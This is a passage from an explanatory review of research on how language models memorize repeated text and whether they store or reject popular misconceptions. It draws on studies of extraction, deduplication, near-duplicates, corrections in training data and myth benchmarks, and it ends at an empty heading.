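Neither result is universal. *Fake News are Easier, More Emotional and Less Complex* (Reali, 2025) found that false Spanish news articles had simpler sentences and more familiar words. *Variation between credible and non-credible news across topics* (2024) reviews one study that found fake articles to be shorter and more repetitive in vocabulary, and another that found disinformation prone to spelling mistakes and erratic punctuation. Such errors would make the text harder to predict, because a model gives an unusual misspelling a low probability.

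Even if false articles used a consistently narrower vocabulary, they would not necessarily have lower entropy. Lexical diversity depends on how many different words a text contains relative to its length, whereas entropy depends on how well the earlier words predict the next one. A record of 1,000 fair coin tosses contains only the words "heads" and "tails", so its lexical diversity is extremely low, but it takes 1,000 bits to encode because each result is unpredictable. "We only use 10% of our brains" doesn't repeat a word, so its lexical diversity is as high as possible, but a model that has seen the sentence many times can encode its ending in almost no bits.

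Lexical diversity measures how often a writer reuses words within an article, whereas the repetition objection depends on many writers making the same claim in different articles. A collection of false articles could therefore have a small vocabulary without ever repeating a claim. If a collection instead consisted of one elaborate paragraph that thousands of people had pasted, its readability score would not reflect how little capacity a model needed to store it.

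A rough calculation suggests that a smaller vocabulary saves far fewer bits than matching a message to a stored copy. Suppose false text differed from true text only in having a vocabulary 15% smaller, with every word equally likely. This would save log₂(1/0.85), or about 0.23 bits per word, which is about 8 bits over a 35-word message. A model that matches the message to one it has stored saves nearly all the bits the message would otherwise take.

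### True statements spread by copying too

People copy proverbs, definitions and textbook facts as readily as they copy misconceptions. Many students can recite, in much the same words, that mitochondria are the powerhouse of the cell without being able to explain it. The Yule process has no term for truth, and the mechanisms that stabilize wording work on any sentence worth passing on. News reports of official statements also change in retelling, so *Understanding how news cycles unfold from the original source* (Friggeri, Tan and Adamic, 2016) compared coverage with press releases from the US Federal Reserve's policy committee and speeches by President Obama.

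In a separate sample of photos that Facebook users shared in July and August 2013, Friggeri, Adamic and colleagues found that true rumors spread further than false ones. Each upload of a true rumor led to 163 shares on average, against 108 for a false one. False rumors made up 62% of the chains of shares in the sample and true ones 9%. These proportions are uncertain, because the researchers could identify a rumor only if someone had commented with a link to its entry on Snopes, a fact-checking website, and users were more likely to do this for false rumors.

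According to the same research, Snopes had documented 4,761 distinct rumors, of which 45%, or about 2,100, were false. That is well below the 10,000 misconceptions assumed in the earlier estimate of storage. But a fact-checking website covers only the claims that its staff notice and choose to investigate. Family beliefs, local legends and errors confined to one profession rarely reach it, and they could outnumber the famous misconceptions many times over. The Snopes figure supports the premise that widely known errors are few, but it doesn't measure how much of the false text in a training set consists of them.

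Copying gives falsehoods no general advantage over truths, because stable wording is easy to predict whether or not it is true. But the boiling point of water also helps a model predict recipes and laboratory reports, while the figure of 823 years helps it predict only copies of the message and replies to them. Whether a model stores that figure therefore depends heavily on how training treats repeated text.

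## How language models memorize duplicated and reworded text

Researchers test whether a model has memorized a passage by giving it the beginning and checking whether it produces the rest exactly. These tests show that repetition makes memorization much more likely, and related experiments show that small changes in wording weaken the effect only a little. But the passages are usually far longer than "we only use 10% of our brains", so the results don't apply directly to a short claim that people word in many ways.

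### The extraction test

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) provides the standard version of the test. A string s is extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contains some k-token string p followed by s, and the model outputs s when given p and made to choose the most probable token at every step (greedy decoding). For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

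In their main experiments, Carlini and colleagues took training passages of up to 500 tokens, held back the last 50 and gave the model the rest. They counted a passage as memorized only if the model reproduced all 50 tokens (about 25 words) exactly. Recent work uses the same method, sometimes with shorter passages. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) gives models the first 16, 32 or 50 tokens of a passage and requires them to reproduce the same number of tokens that follow.

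A model can fail this test on text it has partly stored, because a single wrong token is enough. It can also fail by reproducing a different continuation of the same prompt from its training data. In one check on passages repeated 100 times, Carlini and colleagues found that 15.8% of outputs matched the expected continuation, but 32.6% appeared after the same prompt somewhere in the training data. A model could fail in the same way on a popular claim with several common endings.

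### How memorization rises with repetition

Carlini and colleagues tested the GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on the Pile, the 825-gigabyte public dataset used to train them. Because a random sample would have contained very few highly repeated passages, they grouped passages by how often they occurred, from 2 to 900 times, and drew 1,000 from each group. The share of passages a model could complete rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of repetitions, so going from 10 copies to 20 raised it about as much as going from 100 to 200. Models rarely completed passages that occurred only a few times, but the 2.7-billion-parameter model, given 150 tokens of context, completed 53.6% of those repeated 100 times.

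Larger models memorized more, with a tenfold increase in parameters raising the share of completed passages by 19 percentage points. To check that larger models weren't just better at guessing, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on other web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases.

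Longer prompts also revealed more memorization. The largest model completed 33% of passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. These percentages come from a sample chosen to include many duplicates. In a random sample of the Pile, the same model completed 7% of passages even with 950 tokens of context.

How easily a model memorizes a passage depends on its content as well as the number of copies. For T5, a family of models trained to fill in missing tokens, passages repeated 138 to 158 times were easier to memorize than those repeated 159 to 196 times, because many in the less repeated group were mostly blank space. More generally, naturally repeated passages may differ from rare ones in ways that make them easier to memorize.

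Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Hubble* by choosing at random which texts to repeat. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into training data between 0 and 256 times, then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Memorization again rose with repetition, and the larger models needed fewer copies. Memorization also depended on how frequent a text was relative to the whole training set, so the same number of copies had less effect in a training set of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. Larger training sets do little to dilute popular misconceptions, though, because a larger sample of the web will usually contain more copies of them.

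Models also forgot texts that stopped appearing. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, the final model did not retain them. When they inserted the texts only during the last quarter, the model retained more than if the copies had been spread throughout. A common misconception is unlikely to be absent from training for long, because it occurs in many kinds of text and developers normally shuffle their data.

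Other recent studies also find that larger models memorize more, but raise doubts about how memorization is tested. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) finds that much memorization happens early in training, and questions whether an exact 32-token match is a robust definition. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) reports less memorization in 1-billion-parameter models than in 3-billion-parameter ones. At both sizes, recall was much better from the start of a repeated excerpt than from random points within it. This is a reason for caution about misconceptions, which often appear in the middle of otherwise unrelated articles.

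### What deduplication removes

Developers usually remove duplicates before training. Carlini and colleagues measured the effect using three models with 1.5 billion parameters each, trained on different versions of C4, a large collection of web pages. The first was trained on the original text, the second on a version with near-duplicate documents removed, and the third on a version with repeated strings of 50 tokens removed.

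The model trained on text without repeated strings memorized 1.2% of the passages that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original text, while the model trained on the original memorized 3.6%. Deduplication reduced memorization for passages with up to about 100 copies, but not for those with more. Passages with at least 408 copies were easier to extract than those in any less frequent group. Carlini and colleagues suspect that deduplication methods fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text inevitably miss some copies. If these methods miss the same proportion of every passage's copies, the most repeated passages will still have many left.

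A short misconception presents a different problem, because deduplication isn't designed to find it. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented family of models, describes three stages:

1. Remove identical documents, which left 12.7 billion.
2. Remove near-duplicate documents, found by comparing the five-token sequences they contain.
3. Remove repeated passages within documents, using repeated sequences of 500 bytes.

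"We only use 10% of our brains" is only 29 bytes long, and none of these stages would remove it if it appeared in 1,000 otherwise different articles. The Facebook message about health care, at 35 words, would also be too short for the third stage, although the first two could remove pages that contained little else. Deduplication can therefore greatly reduce the number of copied articles but leave in place a slogan that many people wrote independently.

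### How much a near-duplicate contributes

The experiments described so far count exact copies. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) tested whether slightly altered copies also help a model memorize the original. They used a language model to write 100 passages of 100 tokens each, and made nine altered copies of each passage by using another model to replace randomly chosen tokens with ones plausible in the same positions. They inserted each original and its nine altered copies into a public-domain book, then trained an existing 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 such books.

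The researchers measured memorization by comparing the model's loss on the original passages with its loss on new passages of the same kind. Some passages are easier to predict than others, so they divided each loss by a reference model's loss on the same passage. They then calculated the AUC, which is the chance that a passage from the training data has a lower ratio than an unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 means the ratios can't distinguish the two.

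| Copies in the training data | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| The original and nine copies with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| The original and nine copies with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| The original only | 0.59 |

Nine more exact copies raised the AUC score by 0.31. Nine copies with 4 tokens replaced raised it by 0.28, or about 90% as much, and nine copies with 32 tokens replaced raised it about 29% as much. These percentages are only a rough guide, because AUC doesn't rise in proportion to the amount memorized. A later version of the study gives lower figures for light edits. According to Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, near-duplicates with 10% of their content changed had 60–80% of the effect of exact copies, and text with half its content changed still contributed.

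Near-duplicates are common in real training data. Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of the repeated sequences they examined in the Pile also had a near-duplicate with at most four tokens replaced, and 10% had at least as many near-duplicates as exact copies. Counts of exact repetitions, including those used by Carlini and colleagues, therefore understate how often a model was trained on much the same text. Near-duplicates are also hard to remove. Replacing four evenly spaced tokens in a 100-token passage was enough to avoid deduplication based on shared 50-token strings.

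This applies well to the calendar message, where users changed the month and little else, but less well to ordinary paraphrase. "Humans access just a tenth of their mental capacity" makes almost the same claim as "we only use 10% of our brains", but the only word they share is "of".

Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied rewording of this kind in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*. Training on a document changes a model's weights in a direction given by the document's gradient. They took 1,000 educational web pages, altered them or translated them into Chinese, French and German, and compared the gradient of each original with that of its new version. In smaller models, the gradients of a page and its translation were often no more similar than those of two unrelated English pages, but in more capable models they were clearly more similar.

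To explain this, Kazdan and colleagues treat each gradient as the sum of a part common to all documents, a part due to meaning and a part due to wording. Let ρ be the share of the gradient's squared size that comes from meaning, after the common part is removed. The remaining gradients of two documents with the same meaning but different wording then have an expected similarity of about ρ. Paraphrases act like unrelated text when ρ is near 0 and almost like exact copies when it is near 1. The evidence suggests that ρ rises as models become more capable, so varied wording should protect larger models less against storing a misconception.

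The experiment measured how documents would change the weights, not what a model later retained. Kazdan and colleagues also trained models on repeated data, but they used exact copies as a stand-in for paraphrases because the models they could afford to train were too small to detect when differently worded texts had the same meaning.

### Repeated text and predictable text

A model can complete a passage exactly without having memorized that particular passage. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, sort exact completions into three types:

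- Recitation is the completion of a passage with at least six duplicates in the training data, such as a software license or a Bible verse.
- Reconstruction is the completion of a passage with a simple pattern, such as a repeated phrase or a series of increasing numbers.
- Recollection is the completion of any other passage.

Under this scheme, a model that completes a slogan it has seen thousands of times is reciting, while one that produces wrong answers from a single faulty arithmetic rule is doing something closer to reconstruction.

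Prashanth and colleagues applied the scheme to models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Recitation accounted for most exact completions at every size, which supports the claim that models readily memorize repeated text. Recollection grew from 4.49% of completions in the smallest model to 11.34% in the largest.

Much of the recollected text was legal or religious and closely resembled other text in the training data. Yet passages with more near-duplicates were no more likely to be recollected, and were sometimes less likely. This seems to conflict with the findings of Shilov and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Near-duplicates can strengthen a model's memorization of a passage while making the passage harder to reproduce exactly, since the same opening can lead to several versions.

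Predictability can account for a large share of exact or nearly exact completions. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that a model with 32 billion parameters completed 1.6% of a set of Python functions almost word for word. A reference model, used to estimate how many functions a model could complete without memorizing them, completed 1.2%. Only 0.5% of the functions were completed by the first model but not by the reference model.

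Predictable text can take longer to memorize. Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, trained models repeatedly on random strings of letters. Strings with lower entropy, such as those using only two letters, were easier to guess at first but took longer to memorize. This may be because memorizing each letter saves only 1 bit when there are two to choose from, compared with 4.7 bits when there are 26.

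The low entropy of a slogan's wording is therefore not a reason to expect faster memorization. Its shortness is a better reason, because Speicher and colleagues found that shorter strings were easier to memorize. As models saw a string more often, they also needed less of the preceding text to recall the next token, which would make a very common claim easier to elicit with a short prompt.

### Testing a claim instead of a passage

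The extraction test would be too strict for misconceptions because a model that repeats the 10% claim in new words fails. A version shortened to fit a single sentence could be too lenient. A model given "We only use 10% of our" might answer "brains" because the word fits, and the prompt already contains the false number. A more informative test would compare the probabilities of several percentages after "the share of our brains that we use is".

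Wei and colleagues used a test of this kind for some of their inserted texts, comparing the model's loss on alternative answers. On three sets of test questions, a single insertion raised accuracy. Measuring loss directly also detected memorization that exact matching missed. For Wikipedia passages in one of the larger models, the loss differed significantly after 4 copies, while exact matching showed a significant difference only after 16.

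But a model that stores text in one form can't always use it in another. Wei and colleagues inserted questions from WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, in two formats. When they tested a question in the format the model had not seen, accuracy was lower than on completely new questions. Models trained on paraphrases of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, also failed to answer the originals.

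Wei and colleagues' results for biographies were more favorable to the repetition objection. When given most of a person's biography, the larger model could supply the missing detail with nearly 100% accuracy after 16 copies. It was much less accurate when given only the name. At high levels of repetition, a model trained on different paraphrases of each biography did better with only the name than one trained on exact copies. Someone who asks a chatbot how much of the brain people use also supplies little context, so varied wording could make the misconception easier to retrieve.

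### How often a fact occurs

Tests of factual recall provide the most relevant evidence for a misconception with many wordings. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal and colleagues found that a model links two named things more reliably when they appear together more often in its training data. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues extended this work to 12 languages. They asked a 7-billion-parameter model about 1,197 facts, such as the capital of France, and for each fact counted the training documents that contained both names, such as "France" and "Paris" or their equivalents in another language.

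The probability of a correct answer rose with the logarithm of this count. The correlation was 0.93 late in training and was already strong after about 125 billion tokens. Some rare facts in other languages were exceptions. The model could recall them because their English versions were common, so it had stored something more general than a string of words. But this transfer was limited and mostly involved names.

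Frequency predicts recall of individual facts less well than the correlation suggests. A rule that predicted success for every English fact found in at least 108 documents was right 82% of the time. Since the model answered about 80% of the English questions correctly, predicting success every time would have been almost as accurate. The counts also don't prove that frequency caused the recall, because common facts may be easier to learn for other reasons. The random insertions by Wei and colleagues are better evidence of causation, although they cover fewer kinds of text.

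Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) separated language models' memory of wording from their memory of facts in *FictionalQA*. They had a language model invent events, write a sheet of facts about each one, and turn the sheets into news articles, blog posts and other documents. They then trained existing models on either the sheets or the documents and asked them multiple-choice questions about the events.

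Models trained on the fact sheets memorized them almost perfectly but improved least on the questions, while training on the varied documents produced larger gains. Part of the difference may be because there were only 100 sheets, and models saw each one more often during training. The questions also didn't test only factual memory. A model trained on some events improved almost as much on questions about events it had never seen, probably because it had learned what the invented stories were generally like.

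Even so, these results weaken the repetition objection's premise that a misconception must have stable wording. Although fixed wording helps a model recite a sentence, varied wording may help it answer questions about the claim. How common the claim is matters more than whether its wording is stable. Counting documents that mention both "brain" and "10%" is not enough to measure this, because many of them explain that the claim is false.

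## Training data that contains both a misconception and its correction

People mostly write corrections for errors that many readers have already seen. If one writer gives the wrong year for a battle, probably nobody will publish a correction, but the claim that people use only 10% of their brains is worth correcting because so many people repeat it. A misconception repeated often enough to be worth storing therefore also tends to be refuted in the training data.

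The number of refutations depends on where people are writing. *Angry but Accurate* (2026) collected tweets from 2020 and 2021 about false COVID-19 claims and sorted them with a classifier. Of the tweets that took a side, 195,922 supported a false claim and 68,815 (26%) opposed one. The classifier labeled about 83% of test examples correctly, so these counts are approximate. For the Facebook hoax about account fees, the share of corrections was far smaller.

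Corrections tend to repeat what they correct. A fact-checker who writes "It is a myth that we only use 10% of our brains" adds another copy of the false claim to the training data. This copy can help a model memorize the wording, but it also gives the model an example of a writer denying the claim.

### What a predictor gains by learning who says what

In the earlier worked example, with 800 false answers and 200 true ones, frequency matching needed about 722 bits. Suppose now that the answers come from three kinds of context:

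| Context | Answers | Probability of the false answer | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumor page | 800 | 95% | 229 |
| Fact-check | 100 | 5% | 29 |
| Neutral question | 100 | 35% | 93 |

The total is still 800 false answers, but a predictor that recognizes the context needs only about 351 bits to encode the answers, which saves another 371. The predictor also has to store which answer goes with which context and how to recognize a fact-check. Recognizing fact-checks helps with thousands of other misconceptions too, so each one accounts for only a small share of that extra storage.

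In this example, the false answer is four times as common as the true one overall, but a model that has learned the table gives the false answer a probability of only 35% after a neutral question. We therefore can't predict how a model will answer just from how often people repeat a misconception.

Often the text so far doesn't make the context clear. The model then has to average over the possibilities:

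P(false answer | text) = Σ P(context | text) × P(false answer | context).

The question "Why do people use only 10% of their brains?" is phrased as it might be on a rumor page. If this wording makes a rumor page and a neutral question equally likely, the probability of the false answer is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 35%, or 65%. The wording raises the probability from 35% without changing the information stored in the model.

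A model can store a claim and its usual contexts without treating the claim as true. If a model treated the claim that people use only 10% of their brains as a fact, it would use it in other predictions. For example, it might predict that most small strokes do no harm, which would make it worse at predicting medical text. A model that has stored an accurate description of who makes the claim, and in which contexts, can predict what people write on rumor pages without using the claim anywhere else.

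### Counting support and refutation in real training data

*Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) estimated how much training text supports and opposes 12 disputed medical claims. The researchers searched three public datasets, Dolma, C4 and RedPajama, for documents containing both of a claim's keywords, such as "vaccines" and "autism". The two words often appeared in the same document without any connection, so they kept only documents with the keywords within 200 characters of each other, up to 100 per claim. GPT-4o then labeled each document as supporting the claim, opposing it or unknown.

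The table gives results for six of the keyword pairs. C4 predates COVID-19, so it has no figures for two of them.

| Keywords | Support in Dolma | Supporting documents in Dolma (estimate) | Support in C4 | Support in RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines, autism | 31% | 46,000 | 44% | 25% |
| Ivermectin, COVID | 30% | 27,000 | – | 35% |
| 5G, COVID | 13% | 7,000 | – | 4% |
| Fluoride, cancer | 61% | 5,000 | 75% | 56% |
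| Magnet therapy, arthritis | 66% | 330 | 95% | 54% |
| Vaccines, microchips | 4% | 330 | 4% | 10% |

The document counts are extrapolated from the samples and include only supporting documents. If 46,000 documents in Dolma support a link between vaccines and autism and make up 31% of those that take a side, then about 102,000 oppose it. The percentages exclude documents labeled unknown, which were a substantial fraction and included many low-quality pages, such as long lists of terms. The samples were also small, so even if all 100 documents had taken a side, the 31% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

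Dolma contained more opposing documents than supporting ones for 9 of the 12 claims, so a model trained on it would be exposed to many refutations of most of these claims. The model might also be able to distinguish the two kinds of document by their sources. Supporting documents came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and very few came from peer-reviewed research or medical encyclopedias. But Jia and colleagues did not report the same breakdown for opposing documents, so it is unclear how reliable a cue the type of source would be.

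Four general-purpose models with 7 to 11 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions, were also asked about the claims. When asked directly, as in "Is there any evidence that X causes Y?", they denied the claim in 85% of answers and supported it in 10%. When the question presupposed the claim, as in "How does X cause Y?", they denied it in only 54% of answers and supported it in 31%. All four denied that there was evidence of microchips in vaccines, but two offered technical-sounding explanations when asked how vaccines contain microchips. Very few documents support that claim, so a misleading question can elicit a misconception even when the training data overwhelmingly contradicts it.

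The level of support for a claim in the training data was a poor guide to the models' answers. Jia and colleagues scored each answer from 0 for a denial to 2 for support. The scores had a correlation of 0.28 with the share of supporting documents and −0.20 with the number of supporting documents. With only 12 claims, either correlation could easily be due to chance. The best evidence for a connection is that none of the three models with public training data denied the claims about magnet therapy and fluoride, which had the highest shares of support.

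If the models had simply matched frequencies, the share should have predicted their answers much better. But instruction training may also have changed how they respond to medical questions, so the weak correlation doesn't prove they learned to weigh sources during pretraining.

### Sources that are wrong about several things

A language model saves more bits by recognizing unreliable sources if a writer who is wrong about vaccines is also likely to be wrong about fluoride. One error would then help the model predict the writer's errors on other subjects.

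*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) gave an early version of this idea. It proposed that writers who tend to be truthful share other features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model can group these writers into a "truthful persona" without any statement being labeled as true, then infer from the context whether that persona is writing and continue the text accordingly.

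To test this, they trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, as it processed questions about common misconceptions. The best classifier predicted from the question alone whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful with an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of about 65%, which is better than chance but far from reliable.

Next, Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca on true answers to some questions from TruthfulQA and tested it on others that the training answers didn't help with. An automated judge rated 39% of its answers truthful before this training and 74% after. Training on false answers instead lowered the figure to 10%. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which was within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%. The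 larger gain on TruthfulQA may therefore partly reflect features of that test. They note, for example, that many of its questions contain false presuppositions, so "no" is often correct.

Researchers trained small models on equations from invented writers, where each arithmetic operator had a true and a false meaning. In one version, some writers nearly always used the true meanings and others nearly always used the false ones. A model trained on this data could predict which meaning a writer would use for an operator it had never seen that writer use. In another version, each writer was truthful about different operators, and these predictions became erratic.

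Classifiers trained on a model's activations recovered the true answer to an equation at least 92% of the time and the false answer at least 79% of the time, regardless of the kind of writer. Both rates were well above those for an unrelated operation. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the model computes both answers and then selects one to suit the writer. This is close to storing a misconception alongside its correction, although the task was artificially easy because a token at the start of each equation identified the writer.

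### Whether false statements cluster

Ravfogel and colleagues tried to measure how much false statements cluster in real text. They used a dataset in which annotators had labeled events in documents as certain to have happened, certain not to have happened ("certain-false"), or something in between. Among the events with a certain label, 2.09% were certain-false. If these were spread at random, two events from the same document would both be certain-false 0.044% of the time. The observed rate was 0.09%, about twice as high.

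But these labels don't identify false statements. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), who built the *MAVEN-FACT* dataset, told annotators to judge each event solely from the document. A correct report that a planned march never took place would therefore count as certain-false, and a confident report of an invented march would count as certain-true. The events that cluster are ones that writers say did not happen. Writers who deny one event may well deny others in the same document, but this is weak evidence that writers who repeat one misconception repeat others.

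The effect is also small. If one event in a document is labeled certain-false, the probability that another is too rises from 2.1% to about 4.3%. Averaged over all pairs, knowing one event's label reduces the information needed to predict another's by only about 0.0003 bits. Actual falsehoods could cluster much more or less strongly.

Ravfogel and colleagues then built a toy model to show how clustering could produce an internal truth signal. Each training example consists of a subject and its attribute followed by a second subject and its attribute, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct, and otherwise the researchers draw both at random. A model that can tell whether the first pair is correct can predict the second attribute better. With a large number of possible attributes, this saves

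H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

The saving is 1 bit when half the examples are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are. The network learns to make this distinction as follows:

1. It retrieves the attribute it has memorized for the first subject, here "Paris".
2. It combines this with the attribute in the text, using opposite signs, so that the two cancel if they match.
3. It rescales the resulting vector to a standard length. After a true pair, the cancellation has left a shorter vector, so the rescaling amplifies the signal for the second attribute more.
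4. It predicts "Tokyo" confidently after "France, Paris", but spreads its probability over more answers after "France, Rome".

When all the weights were trainable, the network memorized the attributes within about 1,000 training steps. A simple classifier could separate true from false examples only after about 7,500 steps, so the network stored individual facts well before it developed a general truth signal.

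The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, trained on ordinary text, was similarly sensitive to context. It gave the correct ending of a factual sentence a probability about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones, so the correct ending took about 2.2 more bits to encode. This is consistent with the idea that models assign false statements a higher probability after other false statements, regardless of how often the annotated events show them occurring together.

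The toy model is less reassuring about popular misconceptions, because its false attributes are random. In the model, a subject's "true" attribute is the one that appears with it most often. If most of the training text gave the same false attribute for a subject, the network would memorize that attribute and treat sentences that agreed with it as true. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that real falsehoods are not uniformly random. Controlled mixtures of true and false text can test the effect of non-random falsehoods.

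### How models respond to popular myths

In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) asked four models whether each of 50 myths, including "We only use 10% of our brains", was true or false. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 accepted 8% of the myths, Llama 3.3 accepted 22% and GPT-4o accepted 24%. The corresponding figures for people in an earlier study were 63% and 51%. Putting "I truly believe" before a myth generally made the models more likely to accept it, and "I'm very sceptical of" made them less likely to.

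The comparison may make the models look more accurate than they are, because every statement in the test was false, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. Even so, models that repeated the public's majority view would have accepted far more of the myths.

In a further test, Koopman and Zuccon had each model write a passage for or against a myth, then asked it about the myth again with that passage as a source. With opposing passages, three models accepted none of the myths and GPT-4o accepted 8%. With supporting passages, acceptance rose to 65% for Llama 3.3, 51% for Gemini and 41% for GPT-4o, but was only 4% for Llama 4. Koopman and Zuccon conclude that the models store both points of view. That is plausible for well-known myths, although a capable model can also make up an argument for a claim it has never seen. They could not determine whether refutations in the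 training data explained the low acceptance rates, because most developers don't disclose what their models were trained on.

Another study, *On Fact and Frequency* (van de Sande, Acar and colleagues, 2025), tested whether models are less likely to reject statements they consider common. It took false claims about climate change that three models had each classified as false and added expressions of uncertainty to them. About 25% of the reworded claims no longer received the label "false", as did about half of those with wording such as "it is believed that".

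A change of label may be correct. "Some people believe the Earth is flat" is true because it describes what people believe, so a model that separates a claim from reports of it should treat the two differently.

Van de Sande and colleagues also asked the models to rate, from 1 to 100, how often people make statements of each type. The models were less likely to label statements with higher ratings "false". Each extra point multiplied the odds of avoiding that label by 1.025 to 1.071, depending on the model, so ten extra points multiplied them by about 1.3 to 2. The ratings are the models' own estimates and may not reflect how often the statements appear in training data. A phrase such as "it is believed" could also raise the rating and separately change the verdict. The result is therefore only suggestive evidence that models confuse how common a claim is with how likely it is to be true.

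### Misconceptions that come without a useful cue

Learning which sources give which answers improves a model's predictions only if the sources differ. If rumor pages, textbooks and neutral writers all gave the false answer 95% of the time, recognizing the source would save no bits, and the model would learn to make the same prediction in all three contexts.

Moderately popular misconceptions seem the most likely to lack corrections, because they can be common enough for a model to store but not famous enough for people to debunk often. Magnet therapy may be an example. The Dolma estimates imply that about 330 documents support it as a treatment for arthritis and only about 170 oppose it, while roughly 102,000 dispute a link between vaccines and autism.

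Errors in usually reliable sources are harder still. "Stress is the primary cause of ulcers" is on the list of 50 myths, but it was once standard medical opinion, and older textbooks present it just as they present facts that are still accepted. A model could learn to associate the claim with older texts if enough newer ones contradict it. Otherwise, the apparent reliability of the source, which is a useful cue for rumor pages, becomes misleading, because the model should give the false answer more probability when the context looks more reliable.

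## Training experiments that vary the structure and frequency of falsehoods

In ordinary training data, people tend to refute popular misconceptions more often, so a finished model's answers are weak evidence of how much frequency matters. Researchers can test this by writing the training text themselves and choosing how often each falsehood appears and whether it follows a rule. Krestnikov did this in more than 500 training runs, mostly on mathematical problems.

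The preprint has changed a good deal since it first appeared in March 2026. The latest version, from November 2026, uses a stricter measure of whether a model prefers the truth and withdraws claims that failed further tests. Summaries of the earlier text therefore overstate both the preference and how much compression explains it.

### Right and wrong solutions to the same problems

In the main experiments, Krestnikov trained small GPT-2-style models, with between 3.5 million and 86 million parameters, from scratch on 5,000 problems. Each problem appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one, and nothing marked which was which.

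One problem asks the reader to simplify 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x. The correct solution multiplies out the bracket to get 6x + 15, then subtracts 4x to reach 2x + 15. The incorrect solution takes one of two forms, depending on the experiment:

- With random errors, one step contains a plausible but wrong calculation, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. The mistake in the next problem has nothing to do with this one.
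- With a consistent false rule, every problem of the same type contains the same mistake. For example, the rule might multiply only the first term in a bracket, so that 3 × (2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5 and the answer becomes 2x + 5.

These correspond to the scattered and systematic errors in the storage calculation. In a second corpus, each problem appears only once, with either a right or a wrong solution, so the corpus never contains two answers to the same problem.

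A perfect predictor of the main corpus would not favor the truth in either case, because it would match the frequencies in the text, and correct solutions make up exactly half of it. A model can favor the truth only if it predicts imperfectly, for example because it learns the rules of algebra before it has memorized thousands of unrelated mistakes.

### Why a comparison with one false answer is misleading

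One way to test a model's preference for truth is to measure its pair accuracy, the share of problems on which it gives the correct solution a higher probability than the incorrect one. In an earlier version of the preprint, Krestnikov reported a pair accuracy of 83% for the smallest model with random errors, and took this as a strong preference for truth.

But a model that only matches frequencies can also score well on this test. Suppose half the solutions to a type of problem are correct, and the other half are divided equally among four wrong answers. A frequency-matching model assigns 50% probability to the correct answer and 12.5% to each wrong one. When the correct answer is compared with a single wrong answer, it has 50/(50 + 12.5), or 80%, of their combined probability. If there were only one wrong answer, each answer would get 50%, and the score would not be inflated.

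| Measure, for a model that matches frequencies | Four wrong answers | One wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer's share against a single wrong answer | 80% | 50% |
| Pair accuracy | 100% | Tie |
| Correct answer's share against all wrong answers | 50% | 50% |

When the correct answer is compared with one of n equally likely wrong answers, its share is n/(n + 1). In one of the later experiments, the error generator could produce about 17.5 wrong answers per problem, so a model with no preference would have scored about 94%.

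The latest version therefore lists every wrong answer the generator could have produced for a problem and adds up their probabilities. If a model matches frequencies, the correct answer gets 50% of the combined probability of correct and wrong answers, however many wrong answers are possible.

Splitting probability among wrong answers is a flaw in the pairwise test, but it also affects what models write. Suppose 20% of writers give the right date for a battle, while the other 80% are spread evenly over forty wrong dates. Each wrong date then has 2%, so a model that matches these frequencies and always chooses its most probable answer gives the right date. If the same 80% all give one wrong date, the model gives that date instead. A model can therefore favor the truth over scattered errors even when training has no preference for short descriptions, but a repeated misconception keeps its whole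 share of the probability.

The solutions that the models wrote themselves are consistent with this. Models with 86 million parameters solved 79.5% of differentiation problems correctly when trained with random errors, but only 56.5% when trained with a consistent false rule. On factoring problems, the figures were 70.4% and 38.3%. The models trained with random errors got none of the multi-step arithmetic right, so we can learn little from these results about problems that a small model can't solve anyway.

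### The preference that remains

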